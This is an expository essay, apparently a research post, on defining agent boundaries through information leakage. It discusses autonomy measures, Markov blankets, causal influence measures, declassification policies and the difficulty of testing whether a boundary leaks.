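An agent that tosses a new coin at every step has no leaks, but its autonomy is 0 because its present doesn't affect its future. The measure fails, however, for an agent in full control of its surroundings. Suppose an agent keeps a bit and constantly writes it on everything nearby. Someone who knows the surroundings already knows the bit, so A is 0, although the agent alone determines its future. Ay and colleagues say that in such cases we should ignore the surroundings and use

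A* = I(agent next; agent now).

Krakauer and colleagues use both measures together with non-closure. Their basic version uses the surroundings' present state instead of the full history. The table applies their formulas to five one-bit systems.

| What the system does | A* | A | Non-closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a bit unrelated to its surroundings | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a new coin at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
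| Copies a new random bit from its surroundings at every step | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Keeps a bit and writes it on its surroundings | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Next records whether its bit differs from a new random bit outside | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These measures separate agents from noise and from mirrors, which low leakage and active exchange alone could not do. But a rock that is equally likely to be dark or light, and never changes, belongs in the first row and gets the highest possible autonomy score.

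The difference A* − A looks more promising. Krakauer and colleagues call it *non-trivial informational closure*, and it equals the information the surroundings give about the system's next state, minus non-closure. It is high when a system shares a lot of information with its surroundings but can still be predicted without them. The plain rock scores 0, and the agent that writes on its surroundings scores 1. But a fossil embedded in stone also scores well, because the stone carries its exact imprint.

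Krakauer and colleagues expect A* − A to be high for colonies and communities, in which the individual and its environment have complex "synergistic" relationships. But their formula gives −1 for their own standard example of synergy, in the last row of the table, where neither the system nor its surroundings predicts anything alone.

Both autonomy measures also favour large systems. Krakauer and colleagues prove that neither can fall when the system grows, so the universe always has the highest score. They suggest expanding the boundary until adding more no longer helps predict the system's future, and they say adding a second animal's limbs is unlikely to help. Those limbs wouldn't help predict the first animal, but the formula measures how well the enlarged system predicts its own future, and any addition with a memory of its own raises that. For example, adding an unrelated rock with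 1,024 equally likely shapes raises autonomy by 10 bits.

Their rule works better in its combined form, which extends the boundary if autonomy rises *and* non-closure falls. This form excludes the unrelated rock, which leaves non-closure unchanged, and the pocket of air, which increases it, but includes the right half of the brain.

### Whether a matter of degree is a defect

None of these measures sharply divides agents from everything else. Krakauer and colleagues regard this as an advantage. In their account, individuality can vary by degree, and individuals can contain other individuals. Collier's *What is Autonomy?* also makes autonomy a matter of degree, which depends on how a system's own organisation compares with its interactions with its environment.

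Biology supports treating separateness as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no definition would misdescribe at least some living systems. Blood cells act more independently than neurons. Most worker ants don't reproduce, but their colony persists and adapts because some of its members do. An active virus consists largely of components that its host cell encodes, so any line between the virus and the cell will leak heavily, yet the virus has an identity that lasts from host to host.

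A leakage bound also works when agents are nested, as ants are in a colony. A signal from one ant to another passes through the receiving ant's senses, so it isn't a leak from either ant. The same signal is internal to the colony. The ant and the colony are different partitions, each with its own level of leakage.

A concept can be a matter of degree without being arbitrary, because a wide range of limits may all give the same answer. In the example of the sleeping animal, the line around the whole brain qualifies under any limit between 0.2 and 3.19 bits, and the other two do not. If we moved the edge of a cloud outwards a metre at a time, though, the leakage would probably change only slightly with each move, so where the cloud ends would depend on the limit we chose.

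Doubrovinski makes this idea precise for cellular automata. To find out whether two regions are separate, he considers every possible replacement for the contents of one and asks how much information about the replacement later appears in the other. The regions are separated at level k if at most k bits appear for at least three-quarters of the replacements. He then examines how far k can change before the number of individuals changes, and treats the size of that range as a degree of individuality.

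His main example is a rule under which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. He proves that a square pattern q cells wide splits into four separated individuals by step q. The range of thresholds that gives this result grows in proportion to q², so the exact threshold hardly matters for a large pattern.

Other thresholds come from the purpose of the definition. Someone who wants to treat an agent as sealed, and can accept an error of one percentage point in any probability, can use Pinsker's inequality to derive a limit of about 0.0003 bits on the total divergence. A bank that will accept a doubling of a thief's chance of guessing a PIN can use a limit of 1 bit on min-capacity, though each limit would be wrong for the other purpose.

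For a given partition and probability distribution, leakage has a definite value that doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. A critic might object that bacteria were separate from their surroundings long before anyone had a purpose. That is true of their leakage, but the limit for calling them separate still depends on purpose. Two people with different purposes can agree that a bacterium leaks 0.001 bits per step and disagree only about whether that is little enough. Engineers can similarly agree on how much a bridge can carry and call it safe for bicycles but unsafe for lorries.

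The reply is less convincing when calling something an "agent" is supposed to settle a question for everybody, such as who can own property or whose boundaries others must respect. People with different purposes would then need to agree on one limit, and measuring leakage more accurately wouldn't help them agree.

### The grasshopper

The partition has been fixed so far, but agents move and replace their materials. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, once argued that this rules out Markov blankets as boundaries, an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat.

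*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates the criticism with a grasshopper. Suppose a model has one variable for each small region of space at each moment, and the grasshopper may hop in either of two directions, depending on what it senses. A Markov blanket is a fixed choice of variables. If we include both landing places, the inside contains some empty air. If we include only the regions where the grasshopper is certain to be, it leaves the inside when it jumps. No fixed choice contains all of the grasshopper and nothing else. An agent that stays still or moves along a predictable path doesn't cause this problem.

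A limit on leakage doesn't ensure that the line still surrounds the agent. After a grasshopper moves away, the line around its old position may leak very little even though the grasshopper is no longer inside it.

Biehl (2017) makes an older version of the objection in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*. He points to gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. A glider occupies different cells at different times, and which cells it occupies can also depend on the grid's starting state. Biehl concludes that no fixed set of variables can define an agent. He proposes starting from patterns in space and time instead, and looking for those in which every part makes all the other parts more probable. He notes that this property isn't enough to make something an agent, since soap bubbles also have it.

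The main reply to Demski is that variables don't have to stand for fixed places. "The temperature of the grasshopper's skin" is a valid variable that has a value wherever the grasshopper is. One can know that a set of such variables forms a blanket without knowing where the grasshopper is. Demski later withdrew the argument because it had assumed that the blanket's variables must fit neatly into a causal model of the small regions.

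This reply makes causal relations harder to trace. In a model of fixed regions, we can trace which variables directly affect which others. But the temperature of the grasshopper's skin depends on different regions at different times, so it has no fixed place in that causal network. Dividing a boundary into senses and actions, as Critch does, therefore requires another way to find the causal relations between the moving variables.

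### Labels that follow the agent

Letting the boundary move also makes it possible to cheat. In a gas, the molecules in any small region are in a nearly random state. But if we can choose a new region at every step, we can always pick one that has the same 20-bit pattern as the last. The result looks like an agent with a perfect memory and no leaks, although nothing in the gas stores the pattern.

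Doubrovinski prevents this by counting the information needed to find the region. A short program must be able to locate the later region from the automaton's rule and data about the starting point. A given 20-bit pattern turns up in about one random region in a million, so specifying its location takes about 20 bits, as many as the pattern contains. Following the grasshopper takes at most 1 bit per hop, to specify left or right, and the grasshopper carries far more information than that. A leakage bound with a moving boundary needs a similar condition, because otherwise the choice of boundary can hide a leak.

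*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that finds moving boundaries from data. Its input is a record of the behavior of many small elements over time, and it is not given the locations of the objects in advance. It estimates two kinds of hidden variable. The first is a simple summary of what each object is doing. The second is a label that assigns each element, at each time, to the inside of an object, its boundary or the environment.

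The method, variational Bayesian expectation maximisation, looks for simple laws that describe how the objects behave under the current labels, then uses those laws to revise the labels to fit the data better, and repeats. It favours divisions that make the overall behaviour simple to describe. Because the labels can change, an object can move or exchange material with its surroundings.

Beck and Ramstead report correct labels in four simple tests: a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, the Lorenz attractor and a simulated cell. The fuse test is the most direct answer to the grasshopper objection. A flame keeps none of its material for long, so labels can follow it only if they pass from one piece of the fuse to the next.

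The algorithm finds objects that need not be agents, such as a Newton's cradle. Beck and Ramstead stress that a Markov blanket shows only that a system can be divided into two interacting parts "and nothing else". Their model has no direct link between inside and outside, so the labels mark the exact boundary that fits the data best. Setting a leakage bound still requires measuring how much leaks past that boundary.

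### Boundaries that depend on scale

The same matter can have different boundaries at different scales. To predict traffic, it makes sense to treat a driver and a car as one agent, but a doctor examining the driver's heart would leave the car out. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) makes the choice of boundary part of the theory, calling it a "fundamental modelling decision" and treating it as an optimisation problem.

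Fagan first fixes the scale at which to describe the system, then looks for a boundary and a set of internal states that meet three conditions:

- The environment affects the inside only through the boundary variables.
- The description keeps the internal distinctions that the agent needs for prediction and control.
- The boundary leaves out variables that would add physical costs without improving either.

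He selects the candidate that maximises two efficiencies. The first, which he calls "intelligence", is the goal-directed work the agent does per unit of information it irreversibly processes, for example by erasing a memory. The second is the goal-directed work it does per unit of information it preserves. He calls this "consciousness", but only as a label for the measurable quantity.

This replaces a leakage threshold with a choice of the best boundary, but there may not be one. Suppose two candidate boundaries both allow 10 units of work. With the first, the agent erases 2 bits and preserves 10. With the second, it erases 5 and preserves 5. The first scores higher on intelligence (5 versus 2) and the second on consciousness (2 versus 1), so neither maximises both.

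Fagan's first condition again requires the exact dynamic blanket. He can require it because he treats as random noise every detail of the environment that the boundary variables don't capture. Those details still affect the agent, so some leakage remains, and its size depends on how much detail the chosen scale leaves out.

The goals in Fagan's efficiencies also come from outside the theory. Whoever specifies them partly decides where the agent ends, just as the amount of leakage to accept depends on someone's purpose. The car may belong to the agent if the goal is to get to work, but not if it is to digest breakfast.

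## What an amount of information does not capture

Two agents can leak the same number of bits past their boundaries and still differ in how separate they seem. The number depends on which situations we think the agents might meet, and it doesn't show whether the outside caused anything, whether the leak mattered, or whether the agent agreed to it. Some of these problems also apply to sealed boundaries, while others arise only when a definition allows some leakage.

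### A glider in an empty world

Infiltration is Critch's measure of how much information gets into an agent without passing through its senses. To calculate it, we have to assign a probability to every possible history of the world, and the result can depend more on those probabilities than on the agent.

Lenia is a cellular automaton like the Game of Life, except that its cells can take any value between 0 and 1. Some of its gliders keep their shape when things hit them, which is a large part of why they look like objects with boundaries. But suppose the only possible histories contain a single glider crossing an otherwise empty world in a random direction. Infiltration into the glider is 0 because the outside is always empty. Infiltration into its front half is also 0, so half a glider has a perfect boundary by accident. The glider never changes shape, so the state of the front half is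 enough to work out the back half, and looking at the back half doesn't improve predictions of the front.

If we add guns that fire in random directions, bullets will sometimes damage the back half. The front half's next state then depends on damage that nobody could infer from the front half alone, so infiltration into the front half rises above zero.

Markov blankets depend on the probabilities too, but less. If every combination of inside, boundary and outside has some chance of occurring, a dynamic Markov blanket that is exact under one distribution is exact under every such distribution, because only the list of possible states matters. Once some leakage is allowed, the probability of each state matters too. For example, if a bullet too fast for the glider's senses can destroy it in one step, the amount of leakage depends on how likely such bullets are.

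| Chance of such a bullet at each step | Infiltration |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit |

The glider is equally fragile in every row, but with a limit of 0.01 bits it has a boundary only in the first two. Noninterference avoids this problem because it doesn't use probabilities. The glider fails that test in every row, even the first, because a bullet would destroy it if one hit it.

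Rare events also cause trouble in practice. The post *unsupervised agent discovery* describes a program that looks for agents in recordings of changing variables. The program misclassifies variables that rarely change during the recording, so the post's author had to adjust the simulated machines to change state often enough.

One remedy is to take the probabilities from the mechanisms at work in the agent's world. If that world contains guns and scarce food, only histories that guns and scarce food can produce count. This rules out an empty world, which is too simple, and a world that starts in exactly the right state for everything to decay into noise, because no mechanism would produce that state. A model of the mechanisms also lets us test a boundary by *intervention*, which means forcing part of the outside into a chosen state and checking whether the inside changes.

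The other remedy is to measure leakage under the worst distribution, as channel capacity does. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, describe mutual information as a measure of actual influence and capacity as a measure of potential influence, which includes the effects of settings that rarely or never occur. They prefer mutual information because it reflects frequent changes, and because the effects of rare settings are hard to estimate from limited data.

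Both remedies need a causal model. To find the worst case, we have to know what the agent would do in outside states that nobody has seen, and Janzing and colleagues point out that we can't learn this from observation, even if we know which variables affect which. One remedy uses the model to find a worst case and the other to find an average. As with bursts of radiation, the worst case is about 1 bit if the guns can destroy the glider at all, so only an average can distinguish a glider that is rarely shot at from one that is shot at often. The worst case over everything the mechanisms can produce is still safer for guarding a secret.

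Taking the probabilities from mechanisms makes them less arbitrary, but someone still has to choose which mechanisms to model. For example, if the model leaves out glider guns, half a glider again looks like a complete agent.

### A bit with two sources

Infiltration is a conditional mutual information, which measures dependence, not influence. In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) criticise a closely related measure, *transfer entropy*, which is the information that one process's past gives about a second process's present state once the second process's own past is known.

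In the first example, the outside tosses a fair coin at every step, and the inside holds one bit. The inside's next bit is the exclusive-or of its present bit and the coin, so it is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.

| What we already know | What we then learn | Information this adds about the inside's next bit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The coin | 0 bits |
| Nothing | The inside's present bit | 0 bits |
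| The inside's present bit | The coin | 1 bit |
| The coin | The inside's present bit | 1 bit |

Transfer entropy conditions on the inside's past, so it assigns the 1 bit to the outside. Conditioning on the coin instead would assign it to the inside. James and colleagues conclude that the bit belongs to neither source alone, since here only the two together provide it. They also conclude that conditioning on a variable removes the information that both sources give separately but adds the information that only their combination gives, so it does not subtract the variable's influence.

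Their second example has the opposite problem. The inside's next bit is the exclusive-or of two coins outside, and the transfer entropy from each coin is 0. Someone who checked such an agent for leaks one outside source at a time would find none, although the outside determines everything the agent does. Infiltration avoids this mistake because it treats the outside as one variable.

The first example is only a weak objection to a leakage bound. Someone who ignores the coin can't predict the inside's next bit at all, so 1 bit is the correct value for infiltration as a measure of prediction error. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty and object only to calling it a flow.

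A measure that left out the combined information would be worse for this purpose. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) uses such a measure, intrinsic transfer entropy. It would be 0 for the inside and the coin, even though an outsider who knew the inside's present bit and controlled the coin could choose its next bit every time.

Information shared by the inside and outside is a bigger problem, because conditioning can hide a strong influence. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) compares two systems that both produce the sequence 01, 10, 01, 10 and so on. Each has two units, one starting at 0 and the other at 1. In one system the units copy each other at every step, and in the other each unit flips its own bit. If we call one unit the inside and the other the outside, infiltration is 0 in both systems, because each bit can be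 worked out from the other. But when the units copy each other, the outside completely determines the inside's next bit.

The dynamic Markov blanket is also exact in both systems, so this objection applies equally to sealed and bounded definitions. Noninterference can distinguish the systems because it depends on what would happen if the outside were different.

The program in *unsupervised agent discovery* makes a similar mistake in the other direction. It classifies separate solar panels as one agent if they respond to sunlight in the same way, even though no panel affects another.

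### Measuring influence by intervention

Ay and Polani distinguish their two systems with a measure they call *information flow*. Write o for a state of the outside and n for the next state of the inside. The expression p(n|do(o)), in Judea Pearl's notation, is the probability of n if someone forces the outside into state o, overriding whatever normally sets it. The basic version of the measure is

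flow = Σ p(o) p(n|do(o)) log₂ ( p(n|do(o)) / Σ p(o′) p(n|do(o′)) ),

where the outer sum covers all values of o and n, and the inner sum covers all values of o′. As *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) notes, removing the interventions turns this into ordinary mutual information. To measure only the direct influence of the outside, Ay and Polani also hold other variables fixed by force.

In their example, suppose we hold the inside's present bit at 0. The outside's present bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. We then force the outside's bit to each value in turn. If the units copy each other, the inside's next bit is the value we forced on the outside, so the flow is 1 bit. If each unit flips its own bit, the inside's next bit is 1 either way, so the flow is 0.

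Forcing variables can also hide an influence. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, a coin sets one switch, a second switch copies the first almost perfectly, and a lamp lights when the switches differ. If we force the first switch into either position, the second nearly always takes the same one, so the measured flow from the second switch to the lamp is close to 0. But without the wire from the second switch, the lamp could not stay dark in both positions of the first switch.

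Janzing and colleagues therefore cut the wire instead. They feed the loose end with random values that occur as often as the source's usual ones, and they define the strength of the link as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real system and the cut one. If we treat the outside's direct effect on the agent as the wire, their theorem gives

causal strength = infiltration + hidden influence.

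The last term is the divergence between the best prediction of the agent's next state in the real system and the prediction in the cut system, both made without using the outside. The term is never negative and is 0 if the outside is independent of the inside and boundary. For the two units that copy each other, infiltration is 0 and the hidden influence is 1 bit.

Limiting causal strength to ε is therefore a stricter definition of a boundary than limiting infiltration to ε. The unit that copies its surroundings would fail the limit on causal strength, while the unit that flips its own bit would meet it.

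Another difficulty is that intervening on a system, by injecting information and following where it goes, doesn't directly measure how much flowed there before. Ay and Polani explain this by comparing information with a river. We can trace a river's water by adding a little dye without noticeably changing the river, but amounts of information don't add up as amounts of water do.

*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) proposes a measure that does not change the system's probabilities. It groups inside states that the mechanism treats identically before conditioning on the inside. When the units copy each other, the inside's next bit doesn't depend on its present bit, so both present states go into one group, and the measure attributes 1 bit to the outside. Computing the measure still requires knowing how the mechanism would treat combinations that never occur, such as both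 units holding 0.

In richer systems, the difference between observing and intervening can be very small. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) applied both kinds of measure to neighbouring cells in rule 54, a simple cellular automaton.

| Measure of one cell's effect on the next | Average |
|---|---|
| Information flow, with interventions | 0.523 bits |
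| Transfer entropy, given the present states of the other cells involved | 0.521 bits |
| Transfer entropy, also given the affected cell's last 16 states | 0.193 bits |

Infiltration, like the measure in the second row, conditions only on the present, so it may be a good substitute for an intervention if the system visits enough different states. It is a poor substitute when some combinations never occur, as in Ay and Polani's example.

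A causal measure is also less helpful for finding agents. Rule 54 produces gliders that travel over a repetitive background. Lizier and Prokopenko found that information flow was about as strong in the background as in the gliders, because changing a cell affects its neighbours in both places. Transfer entropy with the longer history clearly distinguished the gliders from the background. They think a version of information flow for larger structures might also do so. For now, it makes sense to keep two limits, one on how much the outside improves predictions of the agent and one on how much it can change the agent.

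### What a bit is worth

A perfectly sealed agent has no leaks, so the question of how much a leak matters arises only when a definition allows some. Suppose stray radiation jostles the molecules in a person's fingernail, leaving 1,000 bits there at every step, while a magnetic field sets a single bit in an animal's brain that decides whether it fights or flees. Measured in bits, the leak into the fingernail is 1,000 times worse, even though the leak into the brain has a greater effect on behavior.

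Averaging can also hide an important bit, just as it hides a rare complete leak. If an outsider controls only a vital yes-or-no choice that comes up unpredictably, about once in 10,000 steps, infiltration is at most 0.0001 bits per step. Taking the maximum over time instead of the average doesn't help, because the value for each step is already an average that includes the cases in which no choice comes up.

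Gain functions, which describe what an observer wants, capture fairly well how useful an outward leak is. A rival who wants to know whether an animal will flee gains nothing from learning the state of its fingernail. But the guarantee that covers every observer limits only the factor by which the expected gain can grow, and a 10% rise is worth far more to a gambler who bets a hundred million coins than to one who bets a single coin. To rule out large losses, we also have to state how much is at stake.

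An inward leak matters to the extent that it changes the agent, even if no observer gains anything from it. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch suggests that the error of a decision rule could be measured by *Wasserstein distance* when the agent's states have a natural distance between them. Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves.

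Suppose a magnetic field makes an animal choose one of two headings 55% of the time instead of 50%. The mutual information is 0.0072 bits whatever the headings are. The Wasserstein distance is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 degrees if the headings are 2 degrees apart, and 0.05 × 180 = 9 degrees if they are opposite. By this measure, the tiny movements of molecules in a fingernail would also count for very little.

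A small change can have large consequences. A computer that is about to open a dam may differ from one that will keep it shut by only one bit of memory. We would need a distance between states that reflects what happens later, and people may disagree about which consequences matter.

One way to judge an influence's importance is by whether it affects the system's survival, which Critch's definition of a living system requires. The bullet that hits the glider is important by this standard, but an outsider's secret control over which career a person chooses is not.

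Another approach is to limit only information about things that matter. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019) distinguish information about a particular message from the general influence of one part of a brain on another. They had earlier found feedback networks in which the greater statistical influence runs opposite to the message. A definition based on their approach could allow an agent to leak 10 bits per step about its temperature but only 0.001 bits about its next decision.

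Limits on leakage have to cover combinations of outputs, because two outputs that reveal nothing separately can reveal a message together, as in the random-bit program of Kawamoto and colleagues. Venkatesh and colleagues found that simple definitions of information flow fail in such cases, because information about the message seems to disappear from the system and later reappear.

### Crossing a boundary with permission

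In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch describes two single-celled organisms, paramecia named Alex and Bailey. Alex decides to open its boundary to exchange DNA, in a way that leaves Bailey free to decide, by its own decision rule, whether to open too. If Bailey opens, DNA crosses Bailey's boundary, but Critch says this doesn't violate the boundary, because the exchange followed Bailey's decision rule.

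The amount of information is a poor guide to whether something violated a boundary. A DNA sequence of 100 million letters could carry up to 200 million bits, at 2 bits per letter. A virus that injects 10,000 letters into a cell brings in at most 20,000 bits, but it violates the cell's boundary because it bypasses the cell's control over what enters.

The route by which information reaches an agent is also a poor guide, so the objection applies to sealed definitions too. A Markov blanket allows any influence that comes through the senses and excludes any that bypasses them, regardless of what the agent would have decided.

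| | In accordance with the agent's decisions | Against or without them |
|---|---|---|
| Through the senses | Listening to a friend | A noise loud enough to stun |
| Bypassing the senses | An operation that the patient agreed to | A virus |

Separateness and violation need different definitions. An agent is separate to the extent that the outside can't affect it or reveal anything about it except through its senses and actions. It is violated when something outside bypasses or overrides its own decision. An agent that is easy to influence is not violated when it chooses to let an influence in.

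The second definition still needs the first. Suppose Alex releases a chemical that goes straight through Bailey's membrane and switches on the machinery that opens it. Bailey's boundary opens, but Bailey's decision rule didn't open it. To call the exchange willing, we have to know that little influence bypassed Bailey's senses before the boundary opened. A leakage limit is therefore useful for the steps before the decision, even if it makes no sense for the exchange that follows.

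Deception is harder to classify. If Alex gives off a false signal that Bailey senses normally, Bailey's decision rule works as usual but on false information. The signal doesn't count as a leak under the infiltration measure, and Critch's account of the paramecia doesn't settle whether the deception is a violation.

Writers use the idea of boundaries for different purposes. In a 2023 explanation quoted in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, Critch says he just means the "approximate causal separation" of regions, with examples such as skin, a garden fence and a digital firewall. This definition describes the world but doesn't prescribe how anyone should act. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* discusses using boundaries to specify what would keep agents safe, and notes that we would probably have to add some requirements separately, such as clean air and clean water. Critch speculates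 that rules for respecting boundaries tend to emerge wherever living systems form colonies. He compares this to the Belmont Report, the American guidelines that require researchers to respect the autonomy of the people they study.

In computer security, *declassification* is a precise way to separate permitted from unpermitted flows. *Modelling declassification policies using abstract domain completeness* (Mastroeni and Banerjee, 2011) describes policies that state which property of a secret a program may release. Its example is an organisation that must reveal its employees' average salary for a survey. Plain noninterference is the special case in which the program may release nothing.

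We test whether a program follows such a policy by comparing its output on secrets that share the permitted property. Three employees who earn 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 have the same average salary as three who each earn 40,000, so an observer should see the same output in both cases. A program that prints the average passes, and one that prints the highest salary fails. The policy allows printing the average, which could easily reveal more than 10 bits, but forbids answering whether a particular employee earns over 45,000, which reveals at most 1 bit.

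Declassification also solves the login program's problem, because a policy can permit the program to reveal whether a guess is right and nothing more.

According to Mastroeni and Banerjee, a policy must also specify what the attacker can observe and whether the rule applies only to the final output or to every step of the calculation. A program that briefly stores each salary in a public variable might pass a rule about the final output but fail one about every step. Mastroeni and Banerjee set aside covert channels such as power consumption, so a program that meets its policy may still leak through them.

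We can combine a policy with a leakage limit by counting only what the output reveals beyond the permitted facts:

I(output; secret | public input, permitted facts) ≤ ε.

If the program prints the average salary and also gives off a faint electrical signal that depends on the highest salary, only the signal counts towards ε. We could likewise leave out whatever an agent chooses to reveal. This is harder for a paramecium than for a company, because a paramecium has no written policy, so we would have to infer what it permits from its decision rule.

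Mastroeni and Banerjee also have a method for finding the smallest relaxation of a policy that would make a program that breaks it acceptable. This shows the owner of the secret exactly what they would have to let the program reveal. But if we always relaxed the policy to fit the program, every program would pass, including one that prints all the salaries. So the owner has to decide what may be revealed, and we can't work that out from the leak.

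## Whether a leakage bound can be checked

Once someone has decided what an agent may reveal and set a limit on everything else, they still need a way to check that the agent stays within the limit. The seL4 team could prove properties of its kernel because it had the complete code. Biologists have no such code for a bacterium, so they have to rely on observations. A sealed boundary is easier to check than a leakage limit when the code is available. The limit is easier to check from observations alone, but only if the system has few possible states.

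### Comparing runs of a program

A single pair of runs that differ only in the secret can prove that a program violates noninterference. An engineer can therefore join two copies of the program, feed both the same public input, and use a standard verification tool to check whether their outputs can ever differ. Researchers call this self-composition.

The check can still take very long. Yasuoka and Terauchi study programs without loops whose variables are all either true or false, and even for these, checking noninterference is coNP-complete. This means that anyone given the two secrets can quickly confirm a violation, but nobody knows a method that always quickly finds such a pair or rules one out. Trying every value is impractical for a large secret, since a 100-bit secret has about 10³⁰ possible values.

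A limit above zero is harder to check because leakage depends on how many secrets lead to each output. Suppose a program answers yes or no about a secret, and all secrets are equally likely. The mutual information between the secret and the answer is at most 0.5 bits only if the rarer answer comes up for at most about 11% of secrets. Comparing one pair of secrets can't settle that, so a checker has to count how many secrets produce each answer.

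Yasuoka and Terauchi prove that deciding whether leakage is at most q is *PP-hard* for the same simple programs, which means it is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true for more than half of its possible inputs. Computer scientists believe that such majority questions are harder than checking noninterference, because there is no known short evidence that would settle one. The result holds for channel capacity and, when all secrets are equally likely, for mutual information, min-entropy leakage and the average number of guesses saved.

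Both results describe the worst case. Anyone can work out what the login program leaks in a few lines.

### When the limit is a fixed number

If q can be any number, no fixed number of runs of the program is always enough to prove a violation, whichever of these measures we use. For some measures, a fixed number is enough if we choose q in advance.

| Measure | Runs that can prove a violation of a fixed limit q |
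|---|---|
| Channel capacity or min-capacity | 2^q, rounded down, plus 1 |
| Min-entropy leakage, equally likely secrets, no public input | 2^q, rounded down, plus 1 |
| Min-entropy leakage, equally likely inputs, with public input | No fixed number |
| Mutual information, equally likely secrets | No fixed number |

For a program that doesn't use chance, capacity depends only on the number of different outputs. With a limit of 1 bit, three secrets that give three different outputs for the same public input prove a violation, so three copies of the program are enough to detect one.

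No fixed number of runs is enough to show that a program exceeds a bound on mutual information, because mutual information is an average over all secrets. Suppose 1,000 runs with different passwords give 1,000 different outputs. The program could still leak only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ bits if there are 2⁶⁴ possible passwords and all the others lead to one further output. Min-entropy leakage has the same problem when the program also takes public inputs, because it might leak for a few of them and reveal nothing for the rest.

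Even where a fixed number of copies of the program is enough to check a leakage limit, that number grows quickly with the limit. Checking a limit of 10 bits takes 1,025 copies, and checking a limit of 20 bits takes over a million. Yasuoka and Terauchi doubt that this approach will lead to a practical method.

A result that Yasuoka and Terauchi proved in *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) offers a way to avoid counting. Comparing the leakage of two programs under one prior is at least as hard as counting problems of this kind. But checking that one program leaks no more than another under *every* prior is coNP-complete, like checking noninterference. It only requires comparing pairs of runs to confirm that whenever the first program gives different outputs for two secrets, the second does too.

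For example, suppose a program calculates a delivery charge from a secret address, and its designer wants it to leak at most 3 bits. The designer can write a second program that prints only which of eight regions the address is in. If the charge never differs between two addresses in the same region, the first program leaks at most 3 bits for any prior distribution over addresses. If the charge does differ within a region, the first program may still meet the limit, since it might produce only eight different charges that don't match the regions. The designer therefore has to guess which second program to compare it with.

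### Testing for an exact blanket

We can look for a leak without a description of the system by recording its inside, boundary and outside many times. This is fairly simple if the boundary has only two possible states. We group the observations by boundary state and check whether inside and outside are related within each group. Shuffling the inside values within a group shows how strong a relationship chance alone would produce.

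If the boundary is continuous, like a temperature, no two observations have exactly the same boundary value, so there are no groups to compare. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no test can overcome this difficulty. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every system with an exact blanket, it also detects any leak, however large, at most 5% of the time, regardless of the number of observations. An observer would do as well by ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

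The proof compares any leaky system with a second one whose boundary variable also stores a copy of the inside, starting at its thirtieth decimal place. Someone who knew this boundary exactly could read the inside from it, so the inside would reveal nothing further about the outside, and the boundary is a Markov blanket. But those digits are too small to notice, so the two systems produce practically the same data. A test that reports leakage in the leaky system must therefore report it about as often in the sealed one.

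Shah and Peters also show that some leaky systems differ from every sealed one by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event. Leaks can therefore be undetectable in this sense without being small.

The problem remains even if some leakage is allowed. A valid test of whether a boundary leaks more than ε must also avoid false alarms for sealed boundaries, so the theorem applies to it. The data also can't show that a continuous boundary leaks less than ε, because the inside and the outside might share a long random number in their distant digits, which could add any amount of leakage without visibly changing the data.

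Rounding the boundary's values would give us groups again, but it would also change the boundary. A sealed boundary can appear to leak once we drop some of its detail, as with the sensor whose reading we recorded only as low or high.

The test becomes possible if we know the probabilities of the inside for each boundary state. Shah and Peters propose another method for cases where we can predict both the inside and the outside reasonably well from the boundary. For each observation, we multiply the error in one prediction by the error in the other. If the average product is further from zero than chance would explain, we conclude that the boundary leaks. The false-alarm rate is reliable only if the predictions improve fast enough as data accumulates, and the method misses leaks that leave the average at zero, such as when the two errors are always equally large but have unrelated signs.

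### What observations can certify

For a system with few possible states, a limit on leakage has the advantage that measurements can show it is met. Suppose an outside detector, equally accurate for 0 and 1, reads an agent's bit 10,000 times, and an engineer who can see the bit finds that 5,000 of the readings are right. With 95% confidence, the detector's true accuracy is then between about 49% and 51%, so each reading leaks at most about 0.0003 bits, well within a limit of 0.01 bits. No number of readings could show that the accuracy is exactly 50%, as a sealed boundary requires.

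Large amounts of leakage are harder to establish. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N observations and returns a number that is below the true mutual information with 99% confidence, whatever the probability distribution. They prove that, with probability at least 96%, this number is no more than

2 ln N + 5

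in natural units, which are about 1.44 bits each.

| Observations | Most leakage that such a method can reliably certify |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27 bits |
| 1 million | 47 bits |
| 1 billion | 67 bits |

Certifying a leak of 1,000 bits would take more than 10¹⁴⁹ observations.

The reason is the same as in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. Suppose the outside holds an exact copy of the agent's state, and we observe it 1,000 times and see a different state each time. If there were fewer than about 109,000 equally likely states, we would almost certainly have seen a repeat, so at least 17 bits are leaking. But we would also expect to see no repeats if there were a trillion states, or 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

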